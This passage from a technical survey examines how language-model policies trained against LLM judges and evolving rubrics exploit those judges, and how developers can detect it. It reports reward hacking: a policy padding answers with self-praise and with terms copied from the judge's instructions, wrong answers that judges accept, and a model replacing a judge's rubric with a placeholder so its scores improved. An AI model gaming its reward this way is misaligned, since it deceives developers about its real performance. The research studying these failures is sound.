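Surprisingly, 1% was enough. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that a few verifiable examples keep the judge's standard of correctness stable. The logarithmic reward may also have helped, though they did not test this. If empty assurances raise the judge's probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 on an ordinary question, the reward rises by only 0.095. On a question where the judge can see the correct answer, a wrong solution might get 0.001 and a right one 0.99, a reward difference of 6.9. Because RLME does not divide by the group's standard deviation, one such question can count for as much as 72 ordinary ones. Ordinary GRPO would remove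 most of that extra weight, so 1% might not be enough there.

The known answers also came from the same set of problems as the rest of the training. They could expose empty assurances because these fail in the same way on every arithmetic question. Known answers in arithmetic would be less likely to expose an unsupported claim in medical advice.

### Whether the standard itself moved

A model can learn to exploit a judge even when the judge's weights are fixed, depending on how the judging prompt is worded. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on number puzzles, using a fixed copy of the original model as the judge and testing four judging prompts. The trained model learned to exploit the three less explicit prompts, and its true performance suffered. With the most explicit prompt, it improved by roughly 20% over the starting model, about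 the same gain as when a program checked the answers.

| Training run | Judge's weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simonds and colleagues, three looser prompts | Fixed | Policy exploited the judge |
| Simonds and colleagues, most explicit prompt | Fixed | About as good as a program |
| Zhou, reasoning suppressed | Not stated; a frozen judge also accepted more wrong answers | Pass rate rose, accuracy flat |
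| Rentschler and Roberts, short run | Moved with the policy | Nearly as good as known answers |
| Rentschler and Roberts, long run | Moved with the policy | Accuracy collapsed |
| Rentschler and Roberts, SmolLM3 or Gemma 3 as judge | Fixed | Accuracy peaked, then declined |

Most of these failures look like the policy exploiting a judge's weaknesses. The long RLME run is the only clear case of a failure while the judge was changing, and the changes may not have caused it, because accuracy also declined under two of the fixed judges. Majority voting is the clearest case of a model influencing its standard, because the policy's own answers set the standard, so updating the policy also updates the standard.

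Simonds and colleagues suspect that their fixed judge held the policy back in a later experiment on integration problems, and they suggest training the two together. The RLME results make that look risky without some known answers. A long RLME run with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge would help show whether the shared updates contribute to the collapse in accuracy. If accuracy collapsed just as early, the judge's weaknesses would be the main problem. If accuracy stayed high for much longer, the shared updates would probably be making those weaknesses worse.

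## How criteria come to reward the model's own habits

Zhou's policy learned to write wrong answers that a judge would accept. Criteria can also be flawed even when the answers are correct, if they treat the model's usual style as a sign of quality. A model may tend to write long answers or put everything in bullet points. If the criteria reward these habits, each round of training strengthens them. Checking the answers for correctness may not reveal the problem, because a correct answer can still be padded, formulaic or badly suited to the reader.

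Criteria can come to reward the model's own habits in three main ways. The judge may give higher scores to text like its own. The training method may select criteria because they separate the available answers, whether or not the difference matters. Or the model writing the criteria may be given only examples of what the policy already does, and so never write criteria that reward anything else.

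### Measuring a judge's preference for its own answers

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers more highly than they deserve. It is hard to measure because a strong model that ranks its own answers first may be right. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 clinical questions from US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

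Every judge favoured its own answers, by 1.22 places on average out of a possible seven. The size of the effect varied a great deal, as these four models show (the average places follow from the published win rates):

| Judge | Average place it gave its own answers | Average place the others gave them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
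| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.3 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, more often than any other judge. But the other judges also liked its answers best, so most of those wins were probably deserved. Raw scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, but still ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers.

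Hiding the authors' names does little to reduce self-preference, which was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown on 200 of the questions. Removing the rubric made no clear difference either. The judges must therefore be responding to something in the answers themselves, possibly their style or content.

Keeping the answer fixed cannot separate these two explanations. A model that rates a certain drug as the best treatment will recommend it and then rank that recommendation highly. It may even be right when the other seven judges are wrong. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so their results show how much the judges disagree but not which of them is right.

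### How much of the preference is deserved

Questions with known answers can show whether a model prefers its own answers because they are right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual and coding questions. In pairs where exactly one answer was right, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B were usually correct when they chose their own. In mathematics, they were correct 96.6% and 95.2% of the time, respectively. On factual and coding questions, they were correct between 81% and 89% of the time.

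The results look much worse when the judge's own answer was wrong. Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer over the right one 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on factual questions. However, a judge that believes a wrong answer may choose it no matter who wrote it.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge is just as likely to vote for the replacement, the problem is poor judgement rather than self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, poor judgement explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent bias. In mathematics, for example, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 32.9% chance of winning, 4.7 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers.

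The remaining tenth was unevenly spread. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance of winning, 19.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Larger models tended to keep more of their bias under this control. Chen and colleagues had found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they reasoned before judging. Roytburg and colleagues found this benefit inconsistent, and some Qwen models became more biased with reasoning.

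Some of the 1.22 places that Ansari and colleagues measured may therefore also reflect shared beliefs. The tests with known answers cannot show how much, because they mostly used models from 2024.

### Self-preference with a rubric

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether a rubric prevents self-preference, given that the judge only has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. The paper used criteria that a program could check, such as whether an answer contains a comma or whether code passes a test. It then counted how often the judge marked failed criteria as met, both for its own answers and for those of unrelated models.

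On coding problems, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake when judging its own code. This ratio exaggerates the practical effect, because GPT-5 made few mistakes overall, judging 97% of the criteria correctly. Its code being harder to judge doesn't fully explain the bias, because the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups when the researchers grouped the code by difficulty. On simple instructions, the effect was much smaller and statistically clear for only two of the twelve judges.

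HealthBench has no program to check its criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. Five of the twelve judges were slightly stricter with themselves than with others. Judges favored themselves more on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy. This is unfortunate because developers use rubrics mainly for qualities that a program cannot check.

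A panel of judges from different companies reduced self-preference but did not remove it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measures self-preference by comparing a judge's verdicts with those of independent judges, found that the bias also depends on the style of the answers and on the judge's post-training data. A developer may therefore be able to reduce it by changing either one.

### What self-preference does during training

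These experiments compare answers from different models, whereas a GRPO group usually contains answers from only one model. If the judge gives all of those answers the same bonus, GRPO cancels it, so even a large self-preference has no effect on the policy.

The bias does affect training if the judge prefers the rollouts that are most typical of the model. Those rollouts then get positive advantages and unusual ones get negative advantages, so each update makes the policy's typical outputs more likely. An unusual answer may be worse, but it may also be the only one that uses a better approach. The experiments above do not measure this effect, so its size is unknown.

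Self-preference is easier to see when a developer compares the trained policy with other models. A judge from the policy's own family could then score it as a large improvement when a judge from another family would not.

### Why a length criterion can beat an accuracy criterion

Criteria can reward a habit even if the judge has no preference for it. EvoLM, for example, rewards a rubric for widening the gap between the scores of an earlier answer and a later one. A rubric can do this by scoring any consistent difference between the two answers.

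In an invented example, a policy's answers have become both more accurate and longer after 100 steps of training. The rubric generator writes two rubrics, each with one criterion. The table below shows the judge's average scores, and its last column uses EvoLM's formula, 0.7 × gap + 0.3 for a valid format.

| Criterion | Earlier answers | Later answers | Gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts are correct | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
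| The answer is detailed | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Both criteria correctly favour the later answers. But the criterion about detail earns the larger reward, so training makes the generator more likely to write criteria like it.

There is a realistic risk that the criteria will come to reward the model's own habits, because accuracy improves only on questions the policy used to get wrong, while a change in style can affect almost every answer. A small judge can also recognise a long answer more easily than a factual mistake. Rewarding the criteria generator only for putting pairs of answers in the right order would not fully solve the problem, since length would still predict the order in more pairs than accuracy would.

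The policy then trains on the new criterion. Suppose its answers get longer again but no more accurate. The gap in accuracy is now 0, so the accuracy criterion earns a reward of 0.30. If the score for detail rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the detail criterion earns 0.37. It still looks better, although the only improvement it measures is the added detail that training on it produced.

Known answers would help here. RLCER, for instance, would stop counting the criterion once longer solutions were no more likely to be correct. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens when the labels come from the policy's own progress.

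### Criteria limited to what the model already does

A model that writes criteria by comparing the policy's answers can describe only the differences between those answers. Suppose a patient asks about a medicine that is unsafe in pregnancy, and none of the policy's eight answers includes a question about whether she is pregnant. The comparison might produce criteria about tone, structure or the list of side effects, but it gives the model no reason to add a criterion for asking about pregnancy.

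Rare behaviour is easy to miss in the same way. If the policy asks the question in 2% of its answers, the chance that at least one of eight answers includes it is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. The method will usually overlook it, even though rewarding it could quickly make it common. Faults that all the answers share are also hard to detect, because there is no difference to report. If they all sound too confident, that will seem normal.

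The policy can usually meet criteria limited in this way, so they are less likely to produce ties at low scores. But these criteria have to be combined with something from outside the policy, such as search results, rubrics written by people or another model's answers.

### How DR Tulu revises its rubrics

*DR Tulu* watches the policy's answers for new strengths and faults while also drawing on outside information. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results for each question and writes a set of criteria that stays in use throughout the run. Each training step then works like this:

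1. The policy writes several answers to the question, searching for evidence as it goes.
2. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the evidence behind them and the existing criteria. It writes positive criteria for strengths or facts that the rubric misses, and negative ones for faults such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score.
3. GPT-4.1-mini gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, and the weighted total rewards the policy. Smaller rewards encourage searching, citations and correct formatting.
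4. The method drops any changing criterion on which all the answers scored the same. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps a limited number from the top.

A small experiment shows how revising the rubric can catch a bad habit. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on a single request, to write a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (having a model look up documents before it answers). The only initial criterion was that the survey should mention the first paper on the technique. Some answers contained irrelevant Python code, a known quirk of Qwen models. The revised rubric included a criterion penalizing this code, which became less common than in a run that kept only the initial criterion. The result is only a chart for one request, so it doesn't show how reliably the method works.

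In the full training runs, removing the changing criteria lowered the average score by up to 2 points. Reinforcement learning raised the final model's average from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of the gain probably came from other parts of the method. After 1,000 steps, the average was 59.6 when the GPT models wrote and applied the criteria and 58.3 when Qwen3-8B did both, so a strong outside model was not essential.

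Ranking criteria by standard deviation can cause the problem in the invented example. Suppose four of eight answers meet a yes-or-no criterion about bullet points, and all but one meet a criterion against inventing sources. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.33, so the criterion against inventing sources ranks lower just because fewer answers fail it. The standard deviation would also be the same if a criterion rewarded the worse answers, so the method relies on GPT-4.1 to decide which differences are good.

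The method also drops a criterion once it succeeds. For example, when no answer contains code any more, all the answers score the same on the criterion against code, so it is removed. If the habit returns, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again, whereas RuHarness can restore a criterion it has set aside.

### Answers that praise themselves

A policy can also develop a habit of *self-praise* during training, adding claims about how good its answer is. A sentence such as "The following advice is the most relevant" can persuade a judge that the advice is relevant.

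*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports this in a large training run. The model predicts how software will respond to an agent's actions, and a language model judge scores the predictions. The model learned to add claims that an operation had succeeded "with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions.

The developers responded by mixing in rewards from a program, at a ratio of one to nine, and by instructing the judge to require an exact match wherever only one output could be right. They also removed the model's reasoning before passing the prediction to the judge. These measures are sensible, but the developers did not report how much each one helped.

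A fixed rubric can prohibit only the tricks its developers already know about, such as self-praise, which Kimi K2's rubric prohibits.

### How OnlineRubrics compares the policy with a control model

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) introduced OnlineRubrics, a method for finding such tricks during training. At each step, the current policy and a control model each write eight answers to a question. The control model is either the model as it was before training or the policy from the previous step.

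OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from each model. It looks for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover, including signs of reward hacking, and turns them into weighted criteria. It then merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria. GPT-4.1-mini scores the policy's answers on these criteria and on the question's human-written rubric. The new criteria apply only to that step, while those in *DR Tulu* can stay in use longer.

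These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both use a language model to compare answers, and AlpacaEval also gives a win rate adjusted for length.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Judge's rating out of 10, no rubric | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
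| Human-written rubrics plus fixed general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| OnlineRubrics, initial model as control | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

OnlineRubrics did best on all three measures, but its gain over the untrained model was much smaller after adjusting for length. With the previous policy as control, it raised the ordinary win rate by 25 points and the length-adjusted one by only 2.2. Training on the judge's ratings alone raised the ordinary win rate by 12.2 points but lowered the adjusted one. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from longer answers. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a longer answer can be more useful. Even so, the fixed general requirements did almost as well on the adjusted measure, so the case for changing the criteria at every step is weaker than it looks from the ordinary win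 rates.

The gains were also modest on questions with known answers. In separate runs with rubrics written by experts, the version using the previous policy scored 38.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 36.2% for human-written rubrics alone. On grade-school mathematics, the scores were 80.5% and 79.9%.

The initial model should be the better control for finding habits that training has introduced, because it doesn't have them. The previous policy has nearly all the same habits as the current one, so most differences between their answers will be due to chance. The adjusted win rates fit this expectation, but the difference of 1.1 points is too small to settle the question.

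Rezaei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for adding criteria. They suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. If g is the policy update under the true reward and ĝ the update under the rubric, then

‖g − ĝ‖ ≤ G · W

where W is the total weight of the missing criteria and G measures the typical size of the policy's gradients. Finding a missing criterion reduces W, which lowers the limit on how far apart the two updates can be, although the actual gap need not shrink. The proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs to the true reward. If the method adds a criterion of weight v that rewards only a habit, the limit becomes G · (W + v), so an extra criterion can also make training worse.

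o3-mini is prompted to base every criterion on one of the two answers and not to use its own knowledge. This should prevent criteria that are irrelevant or factually wrong, but it also limits the new criteria to things that one of the two models already does, so criteria for anything else can come only from the human-written rubric.

OnlineRubrics and *DR Tulu* fall between a fixed rubric and joint training. Their criteria change with the policy, but the model that writes the criteria is not trained, so it gets no reward for finding differences that are easy to detect. This removes the incentive in the invented example, although *DR Tulu* restores part of it when it ranks the criteria.

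### Telling a habit from an improvement

The most direct test is to change the suspected habit and leave the content alone. To test a criterion about detail, a developer could cut repetition from a sample of answers without removing any facts, then score both versions. The opposite test keeps the length and style but makes an important fact wrong. Together, the two tests show what the criterion rewards:

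| Shorter version, same facts | Same style, important fact wrong | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score stays the same | Score falls | The criterion rewards content |
| Score falls | Score stays the same | The criterion rewards the habit |
| Score falls | Score falls | It rewards both and needs rewording |
| Score stays the same | Score stays the same | It measures something else, or the judge cannot apply it |

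The second column is useful only for criteria that should depend on the facts. A wrong dose, for example, should not change how a response is judged on tone.

Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, but this doesn't prove that judges reward length itself, because longer answers may also contain more useful information. They describe a more revealing experiment by other researchers, in which some judges still gave long answers high scores after the answers had been matched with unrelated questions. This test is easy to run because it only requires shuffling the answers.

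If a language model rewrites the answers, it may add its own style, and the judge may react to that style instead of the intended change. Deleting a self-praising sentence or removing bullet points with a program avoids this problem. For larger edits, a person should check that the facts are still there.

A developer can also test the criterion on answers from unrelated models, using known answers or human ratings to establish which are better. If detailed answers are better among the policy's own outputs but not among other models', the criterion probably describes how this policy happened to change. The developer can also use Roytburg and colleagues' control, which compares the judge's scores for the policy's wrong answers with its scores for other models' equally wrong ones. If the policy's answers score higher, something other than correctness is raising their scores.

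Models from different companies can still share habits, just as judges from different companies accepted many of the same wrong answers in Zhou's experiments. The comparison should therefore include some answers written by people. Human checking is expensive, but disagreement between judges can help decide where to use it. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference fell when they removed the criteria on which judges disagreed most, so those criteria are good ones to check first.

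## Checking whether joint training worked

After a run, the developer needs to find out whether the policy's answers improved and whether training the judge or its criteria contributed. The developer can't answer either question from the training reward alone. The reward can stay flat because the policy learned nothing, or because the criteria became more demanding as fast as the policy improved. It can rise because the answers got better, the judge became more lenient, or the answers exploit the judge's weaknesses.

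Researchers who evolve competing agents face the same problem, because each agent's score depends on opponents that are also changing. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) compares it to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. Researchers usually address this by testing saved agents against opponents from earlier and later generations, or from a separate run. A developer can test a policy and its judge in much the same way.

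### A table of checkpoints and judges

Suppose a developer has saved three checkpoints of the policy and the judge version in use at each one. Every judge version scores the same saved answers from every checkpoint, and a separate test with known answers measures each checkpoint's accuracy. The numbers below are invented. Bold marks the score from the judge in use at the time, the only score the training curve shows.

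| Run | Policy checkpoint | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | **0.60** | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| A | 2 | 0.70 | **0.61** | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| A | 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | **0.60** | 0.55 |
| B | 1 | **0.60** | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| B | 2 | 0.62 | **0.75** | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| B | 3 | 0.61 | 0.76 | **0.90** | 0.39 |

Down a judge's column, only the policy changes. Along a row, the answers stay the same and only the judge changes.

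In run A, the training reward stayed flat, but later versions of the policy scored higher when the judge was held fixed, by 0.18 under judge 1, 0.20 under judge 2 and 0.22 under judge 3. Each version of the policy scored lower under later judges because the judge became stricter. Accuracy also rose, so the policy improved, but the stricter judging kept the training reward flat.

In run B, the reward rose by half because the judge became more lenient. Scores hardly change down each judge's column, but the same answers score 0.27 to 0.29 higher across each row as the judge changes. Accuracy stayed flat, which confirms that the answers did not improve.

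The change in reward is the policy's change under judge 1 plus the judge's change on the final answers. That gives 0.18 − 0.18 = 0 for run A and 0.01 + 0.29 = 0.30 for run B.

A rising column of judge scores is evidence of progress only if a measure from outside the loop, such as accuracy, rises as well. Suppose the rows and columns of run B's scores were swapped, so that judge 1 gave the three checkpoints 0.60, 0.74 and 0.88. The training curve and the accuracy would be the same, but every judge version would now score the later answers higher. The policy would have learned to exploit weaknesses that all three versions share, much as Zhou's policy did with a frozen judge.

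Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *JoMoHa*, where they trained a policy and its harness in alternating phases. Success on simulated household tasks rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 31.5%. To find out why, they tested two policy checkpoints, each with the same saved harness and with no learned harness. From the earlier checkpoint to the later one, success fell by 47.5 points with the harness and by 34.5 points without it. Most of the loss was therefore in the policy itself, so removing the harness would not have restored the success rate. The other 13.0 points were lost because the harness suited the later policy less well.

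Filling in a full table takes a lot of compute when there are many checkpoints. *Skill Rating for Generative Models* (2018) ran a tournament between 20 saved versions of an image generator and of the network trained to spot its fakes. The generators' win rates tracked progress about as well as a separate classifier did, but the tournament required hundreds of match-ups. A developer with less compute can fill in only the corners of the table by scoring the first and last policies with the first and last judges.

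Average scores also don't show how the judge ranks answers to the same question, and GRPO learns from that ranking. The developer should therefore check how often each version of the judge scores a right answer above a wrong one, using answers from more than one source. *JET* (2026), which uses a judge to adapt agents' programs, compared an evolved judge with a fixed-rubric judge on runs from two programs, one adapted under each judge. On partly completed tasks, the evolved judge's error was 23.4% lower for the program adapted under it and 24.7% lower for the other program, so its advantage wasn't limited to the program it had helped adapt.

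An accurate judge does not guarantee a good policy. In the EvoLM experiments, training with the judge that scored highest on a static test produced the worst policy.

### Held-out questions and the training judge

Testing the model on held-out questions is a weak check if the judge used in training also grades the answers. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) uses this as its main check, and acknowledges that it did not measure its judge's agreement with people or other judges. Rising scores on held-out questions show that the model did not just memorise the training set, but if the judge rewards padding, it will do so on those questions too.

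*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a better procedure, in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 steps, on questions unlike those used in training. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, that is a warning sign. A constant bias in either judge cannot cause this, because it would shift all of that judge's scores by the same amount. However, if both judges prefer long answers, that preference could raise both sets of scores and hide the problem.

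Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the software calculates how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In their four main runs, this measure correlated at 0.91 or higher with the scores from their panel of three frontier models, and it peaked within 100 steps of when those scores peaked.

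The training judge's scores, by contrast, peaked at or near the end of every run. In the medical run with the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The new measure would have been a much better guide to when to stop. But it measures only how well the policy has learned a rubric, so it cannot be used to identify a bad rubric. If the criteria change during training, the developer also has to pick one version and use it throughout.

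### Control runs

Even if the policy clearly improved, it might have improved as much without joint training. Each of these controls rules out a different explanation:

| Control run | What joint training has shown if it does better |
|---|---|
| Fixed judge, same total compute | The extra compute was better spent on the judge or criteria than on more policy training |
| Judge or criteria trained first, then frozen | Learning during the run helped, beyond producing a better judge |
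| Final criteria used from the start | The changes along the way mattered, not just the final version |
| Model practises judging, but a frozen judge supplies the rewards | The learned judgments made better rewards and were not just useful practice |

The last control applies when the same model solves problems and judges answers, because learning to check answers can improve problem solving by itself. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) includes two related controls, one that trains only judging and one that mixes judging with solving instead of training judging first.

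The fixed judge should be the strongest one available to the developer, since beating a weak judge is little evidence that joint training helped. *OASES* (2026), which trains a search agent and its evaluator together, compared joint training with several frozen evaluators. Joint training did better on all three benchmarks, even when the frozen evaluator was GPT-4o.

Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a 1-point lead is weak evidence of a real improvement. With five runs of each version, the standard error falls to about 0.6. Testing one final policy many times can't replace these extra runs, because it only measures how much that policy's answers vary.

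Repeating the comparison with a policy from another model family shows whether the result is specific to one model. In the EvoLM experiments, joint training helped Qwen3-8B but made almost no difference to OLMo-3-7B.

### How EvoRS tested changing criteria

*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that uses the final criteria from the start, one of the most useful and least common of these controls. The method begins with a fixed rubric, and every five steps GPT-5.4 examines recent answers and their scores, then proposes changes to the criteria or to how they combine into a reward. The system tests the proposals on recent answers and adopts the best one, or keeps the current version if none is better. GPT-5.4 itself does not learn, so the experiment tests changing the criteria rather than training the model that writes them.

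The trained policies, all based on Qwen3-4B, answered the 1,000 instructions in WritingBench and took part in 200 roleplay simulations from CoSER. GPT-5.6-Terra, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 graded the results without knowing which method had produced them. These are the averages over the three judges:

| Version | WritingBench | CoSER |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed rubric for each question | 56.5 | 60.0 |
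| Final EvoRS reward system from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| EvoRS, changing only the criteria | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Full EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |

On roleplay, training with the final reward system from the start gave a slightly worse policy than no training, so changing the system during training seems to have mattered. One plausible reason is that the final system targeted faults that only the later policy had.

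The results for writing are much weaker. EvoRS beat the fixed rubrics on 502 instructions and lost on 463, a difference that could easily be chance. In roleplay, it won 145 simulations and lost 49. Li and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling the test items, which does not account for differences between training runs.

The averages also obscure a disagreement between the judges on WritingBench. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 each scored the EvoRS policy about 3 points above the untrained model, but GPT-5.6-Terra scored it only 0.2 points higher. On CoSER, scores from all three judges were higher by between 4.4 and 5.2 points. One might have expected the largest gains from GPT-5.6-Terra, since it has the same maker as the model that revised the criteria.

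Some of the best evidence came from a simple program that counted repeated sentences in the roleplay, because this measure doesn't depend on a judge. The repetition rate fell from 7.0% before training to 1.1% with EvoRS, but rose to 15.8% with fixed rubrics for each question.

The comparison trained every method for 120 steps, but the methods used different amounts of compute. On writing, a step took an average of 802 seconds with EvoRS and 664 with the fixed rubrics, so the fixed version could have trained for about 25 more steps in the same time. Extra time is unlikely to explain the roleplay result, because the slowest method, at 1,037 seconds a step, had the lowest roleplay score. The researchers repeated the roleplay experiment with Qwen3-8B and again found a gain, but did not try a policy from another model family.

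### How much a critic gains by continuing to learn

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) compares joint training against training the critic first and then freezing it. The critic writes advice about an answer, and the policy revises the answer. A fixed judge, gpt-oss-120B, rewards the critic if its advice identifies a real weakness, the policy follows the advice, and the weak part of the answer improves. The policy then trains with DPO to prefer its improved revisions over its original answers.

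Both versions used 6,000 questions to train the critic and 6,000 preference pairs to train the policy. With the frozen critic, the policy's WritingBench score rose from 72.33 to 75.96. When training alternated between the critic and the policy over three rounds, the score reached 76.72. About five-sixths of the improvement therefore came without joint training.

Even the remaining 0.76 points may come from fresh data rather than the critic's continued learning. With the frozen critic, the policy trained once, on pairs that the untrained policy had written. In the joint version, it wrote new pairs in each round. Training the policy for three rounds with the critic frozen, on new pairs each round, would test this.

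There is better evidence that a critic learns something specific to the policy it is trained for. Kim and colleagues trained critics for three different policies, then used each critic to train Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B gained 3.63 points with its own critic, 2.75 with the critic trained for Qwen3-4B and 2.29 with the one trained for Llama-3.2-3B.

They also tested whether the content of the advice mattered by giving the policy advice meant for a different question. Its revisions improved on the original answers by 0.55 points, compared with 2.78 with the right advice and 0.97 with no advice. A developer can test rubrics the same way, by swapping them between questions. If the policy's gain hardly changes, the specific criteria are not contributing much.

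### What outside judges can miss

Rescoring answers with a judge from another company can show whether the training scores depend on one model's quirks. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 rollouts, four for each of 200 prompts. Its top choice matched gpt-oss-120B's for 89.5% of the prompts. That figure overstates their agreement, because ties for first place count as a match if the two judges share any top answer. If each judge had two of the four answers tied for first, random choices would match 83% of the time. Comparing answers in pairs and leaving out ties is more informative. The judges agreed on the better answer in 77.9% of those pairs, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

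All of these rollouts came from the untrained model, so they cannot show whether the judges still agreed once the policy had adapted to one of them. *DRT* (2026), which trains models to reason about images and video, avoids this problem by rescoring answers to the same 1,000 questions at three checkpoints. Advantages from judges in two other model families correlated with the original advantages at 0.88 to 0.90 at every checkpoint. Those judges had reference reasoning to compare with, so judges of essays would probably agree less.

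Agreement is also weaker evidence when judges make the same mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and independent errors would almost never have produced such a case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.5, and that differences in model family, prompt or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

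Judges trained on similar data may also share tastes that people do not have. In a blind ranking of writing samples for EvoRS, three language models agreed with one another on 84% of pairs, but human judgments matched their consensus on only 71%. The human check covered 20 groups of answers, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The instructions given to judges can matter more than the choice of judges. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges favoured the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but favoured the original model on 78.4% when they no longer had it. Outside judges should therefore compare answers both with and without the rubric. If the task has a definite answer, they should also commit to their own answer before seeing the policy's.

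### Human comparisons and fresh cases

Human annotators should compare answers from the first checkpoint with answers from the last, and answers from the jointly trained model with answers from the best control. Kim and colleagues' procedure is a good one to follow. Three annotators judged each pair by majority vote, with ties allowed. They saw the two answers in random order and didn't know which system had written which.

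The number of comparisons should depend on the smallest difference that matters. With ties excluded, the margin of error for a win rate near 50% is roughly 98/√n percentage points, or 14 points for 50 comparisons and 7 for 200. A developer needs about 200 comparisons to have a good chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%, and nearly 800 for 55%. A small sample is enough when the result is lopsided. In Kim and colleagues' comparison on 50 prompts, annotators preferred joint training on 36 and the frozen critic on 5.

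Human labels can also show whether the judge is reliable, but only if nobody used those labels to improve it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5, while another model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions. The judge's ratings exactly matched people's on 80% of the 15 cases used for tuning, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

The full set appears to include the tuning cases, in which case agreement on the other 39 was only about 41%. However, people labelled only the 15 tuning cases, and a model adjusted to match their ratings labelled the rest, so some of the drop may come from the labels. The tuning set is also very small. Getting 12 of 15 cases right is consistent with a true rate of about 52% to 96%, so the judge might have scored much worse on new cases even without overfitting.

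A useful calibration set consists of new questions, answers from the final policy, and human labels. Once a developer has used the set to choose a prompt, a judge or a checkpoint, they need new cases for the next decision.

### A checklist

It makes sense to start with the checks that take little compute, because control runs are pointless if the policy has not improved.

1. Read a sample of the judge's raw outputs and count the ones that the software could not parse. In one of Wahi's runs, a model replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, the software filled in every missing rating as 3, and the measured error improved.
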